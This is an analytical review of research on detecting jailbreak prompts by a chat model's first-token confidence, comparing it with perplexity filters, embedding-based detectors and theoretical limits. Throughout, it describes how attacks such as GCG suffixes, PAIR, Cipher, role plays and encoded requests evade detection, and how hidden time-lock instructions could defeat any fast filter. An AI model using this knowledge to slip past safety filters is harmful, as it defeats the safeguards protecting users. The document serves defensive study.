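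But this experiment is a weak test of whether a temperature tuned on one set suits another. Its networks were trained on CIFAR-10, and their best temperature was 1,000 on every set, so tuning on any of them would have given the same result. For networks trained on 80 classes of CIFAR-100, the best temperature was 1,000 for photographs from other collections but 1 for the 20 held-back classes, which are closer to the training images. A researcher who tuned only on the other collections would have picked 1,000 without learning that 1 was better for the held-back classes.

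For jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues tried temperatures between 0 and 2 in steps of 0.01 and chose the best one on training data that included jailbreaks. To check how much the choice of jailbreaks mattered, they tuned Llama 2 7B's temperature separately on three attacks. The best temperature was 1.27 for AutoDAN, 1.18 for Cipher and 1.37 for GCG. The AUROC for each attack varied by no more than 0.01 across these three temperatures, including for PAIR, which was in none of the tuning sets. This is a fair reply to the objection for that model. It also suggests that small changes in temperature made little difference there, so tuning could not have helped or hurt much.

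### Do the fitted temperatures match the explanation?

Chen and colleagues' explanation for why temperature helps closely resembles ODIN's. They say the logits below the top one are more evenly spread for jailbreaks than for benign prompts. A temperature above 1 should therefore lower confidence more on jailbreaks and widen the difference between the two kinds of prompt. They also say that some models, such as Llama, are overconfident on both kinds, and that temperature scaling is meant to correct this.

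Their appendix lists the temperatures that their search actually chose. They fitted one for each model with the prompt alone, and another with an affirmative instruction, a short sentence such as "You are a good Assistant" that they place before the prompt to widen the confidence gap:

| Model | Prompt alone | With affirmative instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.86 | 1.25 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.51 | 1.98 |
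| Vicuna 7B | 0.95 | 1.47 |
| Vicuna 13B | 1.99 | 0.35 |
| Guanaco 7B | 0.69 | 1.24 |
| Guanaco 13B | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Six of the twelve temperatures are below 1, where scaling makes a model more confident. Llama 2 7B with the prompt alone is one of these six, although Llama was the example of an overconfident model. Two other temperatures, 1.98 and 1.99, are close to the search's upper limit of 2, so the best values for those models may well be higher.

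So the explanation fits at most half of the results. The temperatures below 1 make the score depend more on the runner-up, which would make sense if jailbreaks cause two openings to compete. But they are poor evidence for the conflict explanation, because the fitted values may be partly noise. Scaling raised the AUROC by 0.05 or less in eleven of the twelve comparisons that Chen and colleagues published.

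The best temperatures are also a problem for premise 4, which needs one rule to work across models. For Vicuna 13B, adding the affirmative instruction changed the best temperature from 1.99, nearly the highest value allowed, to 0.35, the lowest in the table. A provider using this procedure would have to collect labelled jailbreaks and refit the temperature for each model, and possibly whenever it changes the instruction.

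## What it means for a jailbreak to come from the same distribution

Rescaling the logits does nothing to support premise 2, that jailbreaks are unfamiliar or lower confidence for some other reason. The obvious objection to the unfamiliarity explanation is that a fluent jailbreak comes from the same distribution as ordinary text. That can mean at least three things:

1. Jailbreak and benign prompts have identical distributions, so any given prompt is equally likely to turn up in either group.
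2. Jailbreaks lie where benign text is common.
3. Jailbreaks are typical of a model's pretraining data but not of its safety-training data.

Detection would be impossible if jailbreaks and benign prompts had identical distributions. If jailbreaks merely lie where benign text is common, only detectors that look for unusual text are likely to miss them. The claim about training data is what Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalization, and it explains why a model fails to refuse.

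The claims fare differently on different kinds of jailbreak:

| Claim | Request plus unreadable suffix | Fluent role play | Encoded request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identical distributions | False | False | False |
| Lies where benign text is common | False | True of some | Mostly false: either stranger or more predictable than benign text |
| Typical of pretraining, not of safety training | False | Doubtful for recent models | Plausible |

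### If the distributions were identical

If jailbreaks and benign prompts have identical distributions, swapping a randomly drawn jailbreak with a randomly drawn benign prompt changes no probabilities. For any score computed from the prompt, the jailbreak is therefore as likely to get the higher score as the lower one. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

The proof applies to any score, including perplexity and a human reader's judgment. It also covers first-token confidence at any temperature, because a given model computes that confidence from the prompt alone.

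Distributions can also be close without being identical. The total variation distance d between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they assign to the same set of prompts. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If some set contains 30% of jailbreaks and 10% of benign prompts, d is at least 0.2.

At any fixed threshold, a detector flags some set of prompts, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most d. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) uses this to prove that

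AUROC ≤ 1/2 + d − d²/2

The proof is easiest to see on the ROC plot, a square with sides of length 1. The curve can't rise above the line on which the true positive rate equals the false positive rate plus d. That line cuts off a triangle in the top left corner with two sides of length 1 − d, so the triangle's area is (1 − d)²/2. Subtracting this area from 1 gives the bound.

| Total variation distance d | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate |
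| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 81% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

The last column shows that a detector can catch 90% of jailbreaks with a 1% false alarm rate only if the two distributions barely overlap.

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* proves a limit on how well a detector can tell machine-written text from human text, and *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) applies that limit to student writing. But the theorem holds for any two distributions, and some pairs reach the limit exactly.

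*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) argues that the limit applies to a single sample, and that many samples from one source are easier to classify. When d is 0.2, 200 independent prompts from the same source are enough in principle to bring both error rates below 2%. First-token confidence has to work on one prompt at a time. A provider might instead pool the prompts from one account, but this would help only if most of an attacker's prompts are jailbreaks.

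### Why the distributions are rarely identical

Nobody can calculate d for real prompts, but the bound lets us infer a minimum value from a detector's AUROC. If a detector reaches an AUROC of 0.97, d must be at least 0.75. Perplexity reaches about that AUROC on prompts with GCG's unreadable suffixes, so those prompts are distributed very differently from benign ones.

Fluent jailbreaks also come from a different distribution than benign prompts, because they contain harmful requests. A reader who understood every prompt perfectly could usually tell the two apart from the text alone, which would put d close to 1. Hand-written role plays are even easier to detect because many copies share the same long passage and differ only in the request, so a search for one repeated sentence would catch them.

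The exceptions are prompts that count as jailbreaks or not depending on who sends them. A toxicology student and a poisoner might ask the same question word for word, and no score computed from the prompt could separate the two. For most other jailbreaks, the text contains the information needed to identify them, but it is hard to extract without much computation.

### Typical text can still be detectable

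Suppose that 90% of jailbreaks and 10% of benign prompts fall in one region, and that benign prompts are more densely packed there than anywhere else. Each jailbreak in the region is then a typical prompt. A detector of atypical text flags everything outside the region, so it catches 10% of jailbreaks and flags 90% of benign prompts. A detector that flags everything inside the region catches 90% of jailbreaks and flags 10% of benign prompts.

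The best possible score for detecting jailbreaks is the ratio of a prompt's probability among jailbreaks to its probability among benign prompts. A measure of typicality uses only the benign probability, so it can't distinguish a region where prompts are merely common from one where jailbreaks are concentrated.

First-token confidence measures how strongly the model favors one first token, not how typical the prompt is. Two prompts can be equally ordinary as text while only one makes the model likely to either comply or refuse. So if every jailbreak lay where benign text is common, the unfamiliarity explanation would be wrong, but the conflict explanation could still be right.

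### Perplexity as a test of typicality

Chen and colleagues used perplexity as a rival detector, with high perplexity counting as suspicious. Their results also show how typical each kind of jailbreak is, at least compared with their benign prompts, which came from chatbot conversations, reasoning questions and a language-understanding benchmark. The ranges below cover all the target models they tested with each attack:

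| Attack | AUROC of perplexity |
| --- | --- |
| MAC | 0.98–0.99 |
| GCG | 0.96–0.99 |
| AutoDAN | 0.70–0.82 |
| Hand-written, mismatched generalization | 0.68–0.69 |
| AdvPrompter | 0.34–0.69 |
| Hand-written, competing objectives | 0.49–0.53 |
| PAIR | 0.11–0.32 |
| Cipher | 0.007–0.027 |

Unreadable suffixes are hard to predict, as their appearance suggests. The jailbreaks at the other end of the table are more predictable than the benign prompts. For PAIR, the perplexity detector's AUROC was 0.27 on Llama 2 7B and 0.11 on Llama 2 13B. Chen and colleagues remark that their benign prompts had relatively high perplexity, so the detector tended to rate them as more suspicious than the jailbreaks.

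Hand-written jailbreaks that rely on competing objectives have an average AUROC close to 0.5, but results varied widely across the 13 templates. On Llama 2 7B, the AUROC was below 0.01 for three templates and above 0.93 for three others. The average makes these jailbreaks seem like the best case for the claim that jailbreaks lie where benign text is common, but only three templates had an AUROC between 0.4 and 0.6.

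Since each template is largely fixed text, its AUROC is roughly the share of benign prompts that are more predictable than the template. The three templates near 0.5, all role plays, are therefore about as predictable as the median benign prompt. Another role play, at 0.84, was less predictable than most benign prompts. So by this measure, some fluent role plays do lie where benign text is common, but far fewer hand-written jailbreaks do than the average suggests.

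Cipher's AUROC of below 0.03 doesn't show that its prompts are typical either. In information theory, a typical sequence is about as probable as sequences from its source usually are, so a sequence can be too probable to be typical. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the single most probable result of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads. But a typical run includes about 100 tails, so anyone who saw only heads would suspect a different coin. Cipher's prompts are suspiciously predictable in the same way, and a test that flagged both unusually high and unusually low perplexity could catch many of them.

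Chen and colleagues attribute Cipher's low perplexity to its fixed format and worked examples. Perplexity is an average over the whole prompt, so a short coded passage may have little effect on it. Some of their hand-written templates also contain encoded text but are at the high end of the perplexity scale. The AUROC on Llama 2 7B was about 0.92 for requests in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, and 0.999 for requests in a simple letter-substitution code.

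These results are a problem for the unfamiliarity explanation. Chen and colleagues argue that jailbreaks are unfamiliar because they contain special characters and obscure their meaning. This describes GCG's prompts, but PAIR's prompts have lower perplexity than the benign ones. Perplexity is an imperfect measure of familiarity because it also depends on length and format, but calling PAIR's prompts unfamiliar would require other evidence.

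### Familiar from pretraining but not from safety training

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) only relative to a reference distribution, and a language model has more than one. Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifiers each had a single training set, but a chatbot has both pretraining and safety-training data, and its users' prompts may not resemble either.

Encoded requests may well be typical of pretraining data but not of safety training data. Encoded text is common enough online for a model to learn to read it, while the people who write refusal examples may mostly use plain language. Unreadable suffixes, however, are unusual in any collection of text.

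Role-play jailbreaks are harder to classify. Pretraining data contain plenty of fiction and dialogue, but famous role-play jailbreaks have been public for years, and a developer can add them to the safety data. The claim may therefore hold for an older model but not for its successor, even with the same prompt.

More importantly, it isn't clear that this gap should lower the model's confidence. If a prompt falls outside everything that taught the model to refuse, the model may treat it as a normal request and start answering. In that case, refusing and answering don't compete, and the prompt isn't unfamiliar to the model as a whole. Chen and colleagues argue that both causes of jailbreaks identified by Wei and colleagues leave the model confused, but mismatched generalization could just as well produce a confident answer, and only measuring first-token confidence can show which happens.

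### The argument that jailbreaks are OOD by definition

By contrast, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust The Typical* that jailbreaks are OOD by definition, because an attacker has to depart from natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses. The strongest version of this argument is that a safety-trained model refuses a harmful request in its ordinary form, so the attacker must change the request until the model stops recognising it as harmful, and every change moves the prompt away from how people normally write. On this view, defenders can't list every such change in advance, but they can learn what safe prompts look like and flag everything else, including future attacks.

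Their detector doesn't read the confidence of the chatbot. Three separate embedding models turn each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together. The detector then compares the prompt with a reference set of safe prompts:

1. It draws a ball around each safe prompt, just large enough to reach that prompt's k nearest safe neighbours. It records whether the new prompt falls inside any of these balls (precision) and how many it falls inside (density).
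2. It draws a ball around the new prompt, just large enough to reach its k nearest neighbours among the other prompts under test. It records what share of the safe prompts fall inside (recall) and whether any do (coverage).
3. With three embedding models, this gives 12 numbers per prompt. A statistical model, fitted only to the numbers for safe prompts, flags prompts whose numbers are unusual.

Ganguly and colleagues took their safe prompts from general instruction datasets such as Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. For the last step, they tried two statistical models, a Gaussian mixture and a one-class support vector machine (SVM).

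They describe their main error rate as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. The numbers fit the reverse, the share of harmful prompts missed when the detector accepts 95% of safe ones. For example, they report a rate of 22.17% on a test with 600 harmful and 1,500 safe prompts. That is 133 of the 600 harmful prompts, while no whole number of the 1,500 safe prompts gives 22.17%. The table below therefore treats the rates as misses. Each cell gives the result for the Gaussian mixture, then for the SVM:

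| Harmful prompts | AUROC | Share missed when 5% of safe prompts are flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | 0.97 / 0.96 | 16% / 17% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.76 / 0.86 | 54% / 45% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.83 / 0.76 | 59% / 68% |
| HarmBench | 0.76 / 0.81 | 67% / 59% |
| BeaverTails | 0.73 / 0.61 | 78% / 88% |
| XSTest | 0.68 / 0.58 | 81% / 88% |

Only the AdvBench result is strong, and AdvBench is a poor test of jailbreak detection. It consists of 520 plainly worded harmful requests, which Chen and colleagues used to make jailbreaks, so a detector can do well on it by recognising criminal topics. PolyGuard, a model trained to recognise harmful content, had a higher AUROC than both versions on four of the six sets.

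The test on HILL is much more relevant. HILL jailbreaks rephrase harmful requests as a learner's questions, so they should be hard to tell from benign prompts. The detector still did very well, with an AUROC of 0.98 and only 2 of 46 jailbreaks missed. But 46 prompts from one method may share a style that is rare in Dolly, the source of the safe prompts in this test. Running the detector on harmless questions phrased in the same way would show whether it responds to the harm or the phrasing.

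### Do the safe and harmful sets differ in topic and style?

In most of the tests, the safe and harmful prompts clearly come from different distributions. The safe prompts are general instructions, while the harmful sets include social media posts, web comments and lists of requests for criminal help. The detector's AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.99 on six sets of toxic or hateful text, but a detector that had only learned to tell instructions from social media posts might also do well there. Ganguly and colleagues took harmful and adversarial prompts from WildGuardMix, but even in that test the safe prompts came from their usual instruction collections.

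The best evidence against this worry comes from OR-Bench, the source of the test with 600 harmful prompts. It contains safe prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake and toxic prompts that they should refuse. The detector was trained on 3,500 of the safe prompts and had an AUROC of 0.91 or 0.93 on the rest of the test material. Because the safe and toxic prompts came from the same benchmark, differences between datasets can't explain the result as easily, although the prompts' topics may still differ.

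Every method Ganguly and colleagues tried performed close to chance on pairs of chatbot responses that human raters had compared. The preferred and rejected responses often differed by only a few words. They attribute this to the reference data, because even the preferred responses contained a lot of toxic language, and conclude that their detector depends on a well-chosen set of safe examples.

That concession weakens the phrase "by definition". If the reference is natural language, role plays and PAIR's prompts belong to it, so the definition doesn't make them OOD. If the reference is a curated set of safe prompts, harmful requests can be OOD because the curators left them out, but then harmless requests on any topic the curators forgot are OOD too.

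Ganguly and colleagues also tested an older score, the Mahalanobis distance of each prompt's embedding from those of safe prompts, and the results give further reason for doubt. The AUROC was only 0.27 on AdvBench and 0.22 on MaliciousInstruct, so by this measure the harmful requests were usually closer to safe text than the safe prompts in the test were.

The paper's own detector reaches 0.97 on the same AdvBench prompts, possibly because recall and coverage detect crowding. AdvBench requests closely resemble one another, so a small ball around one may contain several others but no safe prompts. As in the earlier example, jailbreaks would then be concentrated in a region where safe text is also common.

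Removing the recall and coverage features raised the detector's reported error rate on toxic and unsafe text from between 0.1% and 1.6% to between 21% and 35%. A provider might benefit less from these features, because a single jailbreak among thousands of ordinary prompts has few similar neighbours. Results from a test batch full of attacks may therefore overstate how well the detector would work on live traffic.

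### When can a detector learn from safe data alone?

Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study whether OOD detection is probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable, which roughly means that a learner with enough data will, with high probability, come close to the best detector available to it. They find a necessary condition for learnability and use it to prove that learning is impossible in several settings.

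For example, suppose that 5% of safe prompts are role plays, and compare a world where attackers use only role play with one where they use only coded text. A detector that learns only from safe prompts gets the same data in both worlds, no matter how many prompts it has, so it must use the same rule in both. But flagging role plays might be worthwhile in the first world, while in the second it would only produce false alarms.

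The example depends on overlap between safe prompts and jailbreaks. If they never overlapped, flagging everything outside the safe region would work in both worlds, given enough data to learn the region's boundary. Fang and colleagues stress that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They distinguish uniform learnability, which roughly means one amount of data is enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount needed can vary with the case. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement, and they give algorithms for the learnable cases.

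None of this rules out Chen and colleagues' detector. They chose its temperature using known jailbreaks, so it doesn't learn from safe data alone. But the theorems do undercut the hope that a detector could handle every future attack without assumptions about what attacks look like.

### Why a prompt filter can fail even when the information is there

The total variation bound allows a detector unlimited computing time, but real filters have to use little compute. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this limit can make detection impossible. Informally, its main theorem is as follows.

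**Theorem.** Let G be any generator of innocent prompts with high entropy, meaning that it produces a great variety of prompts. If time-lock puzzles exist, then there are a language model M′ and a generator of adversarial prompts G′, with a running time similar to G's, such that:

- prompts from G′ can make M′ produce harmful output;
- a filter that is much faster than M′ cannot tell the prompts of G′ from those of G.

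A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve, and using more processors at once doesn't speed this up. In the proof, the adversarial prompts look like innocent ones but hide a harmful instruction in such a puzzle. M′ runs long enough to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't.

A filter with unlimited time could also solve the puzzle, so the total variation distance between the two kinds of prompt can be large. The bound would then allow an AUROC close to 1, even though every sufficiently fast filter does little better than chance.

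The theorem proves that models like M′ exist, but not that filters must fail for Llama 2 or any other particular chatbot. One obvious objection is that nobody would build M′, and Ball and colleagues concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum contracts that cost over $60 million.

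They also prove two versions that hold against any polynomial-time filter, even one slower than the model. One assumes that the attacker and the model share a secret key, and the other assumes that the model has a public key that the attacker uses. Both require a model that cooperates with the attacker, so they are even less like the ordinary case.

The main theorem covers filters that run much faster than the model and have no access to its internals while in use. It doesn't cover first-token confidence, because the model computes that after processing the whole prompt. First-token confidence could therefore, in principle, reflect information that a faster filter wouldn't have time to compute. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model cannot guarantee safety. That is a reason to examine the model's own computations, but it isn't evidence that the first token's probability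 is the right thing to measure. Even if the model's computations identify a hidden request, its first-token confidence may be as high as it would be for a harmless one.

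## What the confidence of a first token measures

Premise 3 is that first-token confidence plays the same role in a language model as class confidence does in a classifier. But the top probability for a first token applies only to the word that starts the reply, whereas a classifier's top probability at least applies to the output that matters, its label. How much first-token confidence reveals about the rest of the reply depends on the question, the model and the answer format.

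### Labels and openings

*Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from Llama 2. When the model had to name a president, its most likely choice, Barack, had a probability of only 0.377, because it had learned the names of many presidents. When it had to describe the future of the universe, its top probability was very high, because it had learned only one hypothesis. A rule that treats low probability as uncertainty would rate the answer to the unsolved physics problem as more certain than the name of a president.

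A classifier's labels exclude one another, but "George" and "Barack" are both correct, so the probability of one is no evidence against the other.

The overall size of the logits, which softmax discards, could help distinguish a model that lacks knowledge from one that has many good answers to choose from. Ma and colleagues argue that larger logits mean the model has seen more cases like the current one in training. Logits of 30 and 28 should then indicate more knowledge than logits of 20 and 18, although both pairs give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The size of the logits may also matter for jailbreaks, since Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) observed in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* that jailbreaks shifted the logits of the reply downwards. Any part of that shift that is equal for all tokens leaves first-token confidence unchanged.

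In the president example, Llama 2 wrote a phrase beginning with "Sure" before giving the name, so first-token confidence would have measured how likely the model was to start its reply with "Sure".

First tokens can work well as labels if the question is narrow and confidence is measured at the right token. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, asked three models short factual questions and measured how concentrated the probabilities were at the first token with real content, skipping any punctuation or stock prefix such as "Answer:". This predicted whether the answer was correct with an average AUROC of 0.82, slightly better than sampling ten more answers and checking whether they agreed (0.79). In short factual answers, the first token with content usually commits the model to a particular person or place, much as a label would. Gabriel and Wang warn that the result may not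 carry over to long replies, and that the score can't be expected to catch errors the model makes confidently.

A reply to a jailbreak prompt is usually long, and no single word of it is the answer. But one choice in it, whether to refuse or comply, resembles a choice between labels.

### Why the opening matters for safety

In many chat models, the difference between refusing and complying lies mostly in the first few tokens of the reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) called this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. In their test of 330 harmful instructions, the chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

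Qi and colleagues then took the versions of these models that had no safety training and made their replies start with a refusal phrase. Depending on the phrase, this alone cut the share of harmful replies from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama 2, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma.

Qi and colleagues also compared the chat models' token probabilities with those of the versions without safety training, at each position in harmful answers. The probabilities differed far more over the first few tokens than later. Safety training had mostly changed how replies begin, and once a harmful answer had started, the chat models often continued it.

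Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, give three reasons for this:

- People usually decline at the start of a reply, so the training examples do too.
- Training penalises large departures from the original model, which favours changing only a few tokens.
- Early tokens influence everything that follows, so changing them is an efficient way to change the reply.

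Later work still finds that the opening of a response matters. *SafeStart* (2026) studies the effect of using fewer experts to save computation in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their subnetworks (experts) for each token. In Qwen1.5, using fewer experts only while the model read the prompt and chose its first token raised the success rate of one family of jailbreaks by 16.7 percentage points. That was 91% of the increase from using fewer experts throughout. The share was 62% in OLMoE and about half in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where the increase could be due to chance.

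But the first token doesn't always determine whether a model refuses. Gu and colleagues found that every refusal by Llama 2 7B in their sample started with "I cannot fulfill" or "I apologize". "I" can also start a compliant answer, such as "I'd be happy to help". If a model is certain to begin with "I" but the next word could lead to either refusal or compliance, its first-token confidence is still high.

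Training can also move the decision past the first token. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes models that write an assessment of the request, then a decision, then the response. The changes from training are spread over the assessment and peak near the decision, so the first token is the wrong place to measure the model's confidence in that decision.

### Three explanations for lower confidence

Chen and colleagues offer attention as a third explanation for low confidence on jailbreaks, alongside unfamiliarity and conflict. The explanations differ in what the first-token probabilities should look like:

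| Explanation | Expected first-token probabilities | Where confidence should fall most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfamiliarity | Many weak candidates | Unreadable suffixes and other strange text |
| Conflict | One or more likely refusals and one or more likely compliant openings | Jailbreaks that barely succeed or barely fail |
| Attention | No particular pattern | Depends on which openings the attack text favours |

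Candogan and colleagues provide some evidence that confidence falls for successful jailbreaks. They usually saw one or two likely first tokens for benign prompts and more for successful jailbreaks. This fits the unfamiliarity explanation, but it also fits a conflict between refusing and complying, with several ways to do each. Checking whether the likely tokens include typical openings of refusals would help distinguish the two explanations.

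Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer indirect support for the conflict explanation in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*. They noticed that jailbroken models sometimes add a warning after a harmful answer, so they appended "Note that this is" to unfinished replies and measured how likely the model was to continue with "illegal and unethical". In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this likelihood helped separate harmful replies from benign ones even before any extra training.

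Zhao and colleagues show that a jailbroken model can still recognise harm while it complies, but they don't show that its first-token probability is split between refusing and complying. They measured recognition after the model had begun to answer, and they argue that the model's tendency to continue fluently overrides the safety signal. If something similar happens at the first token, the model could start a harmful answer with high confidence.

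The attention explanation is that the attack text dominates the computation and disrupts the reply. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examined 350 unreadable suffixes generated by GCG with 30 harmful instructions. Suffixes that worked on more instructions received more of the model's attention. The pattern held even among attempts that the model refused, so strong attention to a suffix doesn't determine the outcome. Strong attention also doesn't have to lower confidence, because text that dominates the computation might make one first token almost certain.

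Attention may better explain why an affirmative instruction helps. Chen and colleagues found that, in Vicuna 7B, the instruction contributed more to the first token for benign prompts than for jailbreaks. The difference was smaller when they averaged over the first five or ten tokens.

### How a jailbreak can raise confidence

Chen and colleagues also report that AutoDAN's jailbreaks produced higher confidence than benign prompts on some models. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that every first token begins either a refusal or a compliant answer. Let q be the probability of complying, a the share of q that goes to the most likely compliant opening, and b the corresponding share for refusals. Then

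first-token confidence = max[qa, (1 − q)b]

If the model has only one opening of each kind, a and b are both 1. As q rises from 0 to 1, confidence falls from 1 to 0.5 and then rises back to 1. A confidence of 0.75 can therefore mean either a 25% or a 75% chance of complying. The score shows how close the model is to an even split, but not whether it is more likely to comply or refuse.

Confidence also depends on the variety of openings the model might use. If the model is certain to comply but its most likely opening gets only 40% of the probability, its confidence is 0.40. A conflict between just two stock openings can't lower confidence below 0.50.

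The next table gives four invented first-token distributions and three rules. The low rule flags confidence below 0.60, the high rule flags confidence above 0.90, and the two-sided rule flags both.

| Prompt | Likely first tokens | Low rule | High rule | Two-sided rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open benign question | "Sure" 0.40, "Here" 0.35, "There" 0.15 | False alarm | Passes | False alarm |
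| Plainly harmful request, refused | "I" 0.98, "Sorry" 0.01 | Passes | Flags | Flags |
| Jailbreak that leaves the model torn | "Sure" 0.50, "I" 0.46 | Catches | Misses | Catches |
| Jailbreak that fixes the opening | "Sure" 0.97, "I" 0.02 | Misses | Catches | Catches |

The low rule misses the jailbreak that fixes the opening, and it can't catch the other jailbreak at any threshold without also flagging the benign question. The high rule catches the jailbreak that fixes the opening but misses the other one. It also flags the refused request, which does little harm because the model would have refused it anyway.

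The two-sided rule catches both jailbreaks only by flagging all four prompts. A rule that flagged confidences between 0.45 and 0.975 would catch both and pass the other two, but those limits were chosen to fit four invented numbers. A benign question whose answer has an obvious first word could easily have a confidence of 0.97 too.

### Post-training, templates and system prompts

Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model and makes its replies much more uniform. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens. Post-training cut it by a factor of two to five overall, and from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of some replies.

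Twelve equally likely tokens would give a confidence of 0.08. If only two tokens are possible, a branching factor of 1.2 corresponds to a confidence of about 0.96. Low confidence is therefore more informative in a heavily post-trained model, because harmless variety causes less of it. But if nearly every prompt has a confidence close to 1, the differences between prompts may be tiny, and a rule that flags high confidence would flag most benign prompts.

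The chat template, the set of fixed markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply, can matter too. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the model's internal states at the markers opening its reply carry strong safety signals. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) removed different parts of the template and found that safety changed, with some effects varying between models. No single part explained the loss of safety in the models it studied. Both results give a provider reason to recheck its threshold after changing the template, although neither is about first-token confidence.

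System prompts, the instructions a provider places before the user's message, can change how well the detector works. When Chen and colleagues added an affirmative instruction for Vicuna 7B, the AUROC for AutoDAN rose from 0.16 to 0.79 without changing the temperature. That one short sentence reversed which kind of prompt tended to have higher confidence. On Llama 2 7B, "Let's think step by step" also improved detection of AutoDAN, although it contains no instruction to be good or safe. A provider's system prompt may be much longer than either sentence, so results obtained without it could be misleading.

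### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer. Some begin with a fixed marker, which has a probability close to 1 whatever the prompt. If the template supplies the marker, the first token the model generates is often a stock word such as "Okay".

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found that two reasoning models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 began most replies to harmful requests with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they eventually refused. The paper reports final-layer probabilities of 0.55 for "Okay" and 0.45 for "Alright". A confidence of 0.55 resembles that of the jailbreak in the invented example, but here the probability is split between two words that mean the same thing. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) likewise attributes low probabilities for such words to a choice between interchangeable openings.

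Changing the first token of a reply can still change whether a harmful request succeeds, even when the probability of the usual first token reveals little about whether it will. Making the reply start with "Safety" reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 37.4% to 4.5% in one model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the other.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) shows that the first token of a model's reasoning may reveal little about whether the model will refuse. For one harmful request, the researchers made a distilled model begin its reasoning with different sentences and ran each 15 times. Two of the sentences had the same first token. The one starting "Okay, so someone is asking me" led to refusal every time, while the one starting "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out" led to almost complete compliance, with an average score of 0.98 out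 of 1.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested four reasoning models on thousands of harmful and benign prompts. They tried to predict, at the first token of each model's reasoning, whether the model would finally refuse. Predictions from the token alone had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.60, while predictions from the model's internal state at that token had AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.97. The internal state already contained information about the final refusal that the choice of token barely reflected. The test used which token the model chose, not the token's probability, so it makes a useful confidence score less likely but doesn't rule one out.

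A provider could instead measure confidence at the first token of the final answer. By then it has already spent the compute on the reasoning, although it can still stop the answer. There is also less uncertainty left to measure. Ri and colleagues found that the outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning, so the model may begin both refusals and harmful answers with high confidence.

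### When a first token acts like a label

Premise 3 is a reasonable approximation for a chat model if whether it will refuse is determined before the first token, refusals and answers start with different tokens, and there are few ways to begin either. Llama 2's chat models come fairly close to meeting these conditions. The distilled reasoning models do not, because they start with "Okay" whether they go on to refuse or answer.

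Even for Llama 2, the first token is comparable to the output of a classifier with two labels, "refuse" and "comply". Low confidence means that the choice between them was close, so it can reveal a jailbreak that nearly failed. But a jailbreak that succeeds easily may produce a first token with high confidence, as does a benign prompt whose reply has an obvious first word.

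## First-token confidence measured on jailbreak prompts

The main published test of first-token confidence on jailbreak prompts is by Chen and colleagues. First-token confidence detected jailbreaks best on Llama 2's chat models, whose first token comes closest to being a choice between refusing and complying. But on Vicuna 7B, most jailbreaks from two well-known attacks scored as safer than ordinary questions.

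### How the experiment worked

The paper covers six open chat models, the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco. All six date from 2023, although Chen and colleagues published their results in November 2025. Vicuna and Guanaco are fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama models, so all six had similar pretraining, but their later training differed. Meta trained the Llama 2 chat models extensively to refuse harmful requests. Vicuna was trained mainly on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, and Guanaco on conversations written by volunteers.

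Chen and colleagues turned AdvBench's harmful requests into jailbreaks with six automated methods and 28 hand-written templates, and matched them with equal numbers of benign prompts. They used half of the data as a training set to choose the temperature. They calculated each AUROC on a random 80% of the test data and repeated this five times.

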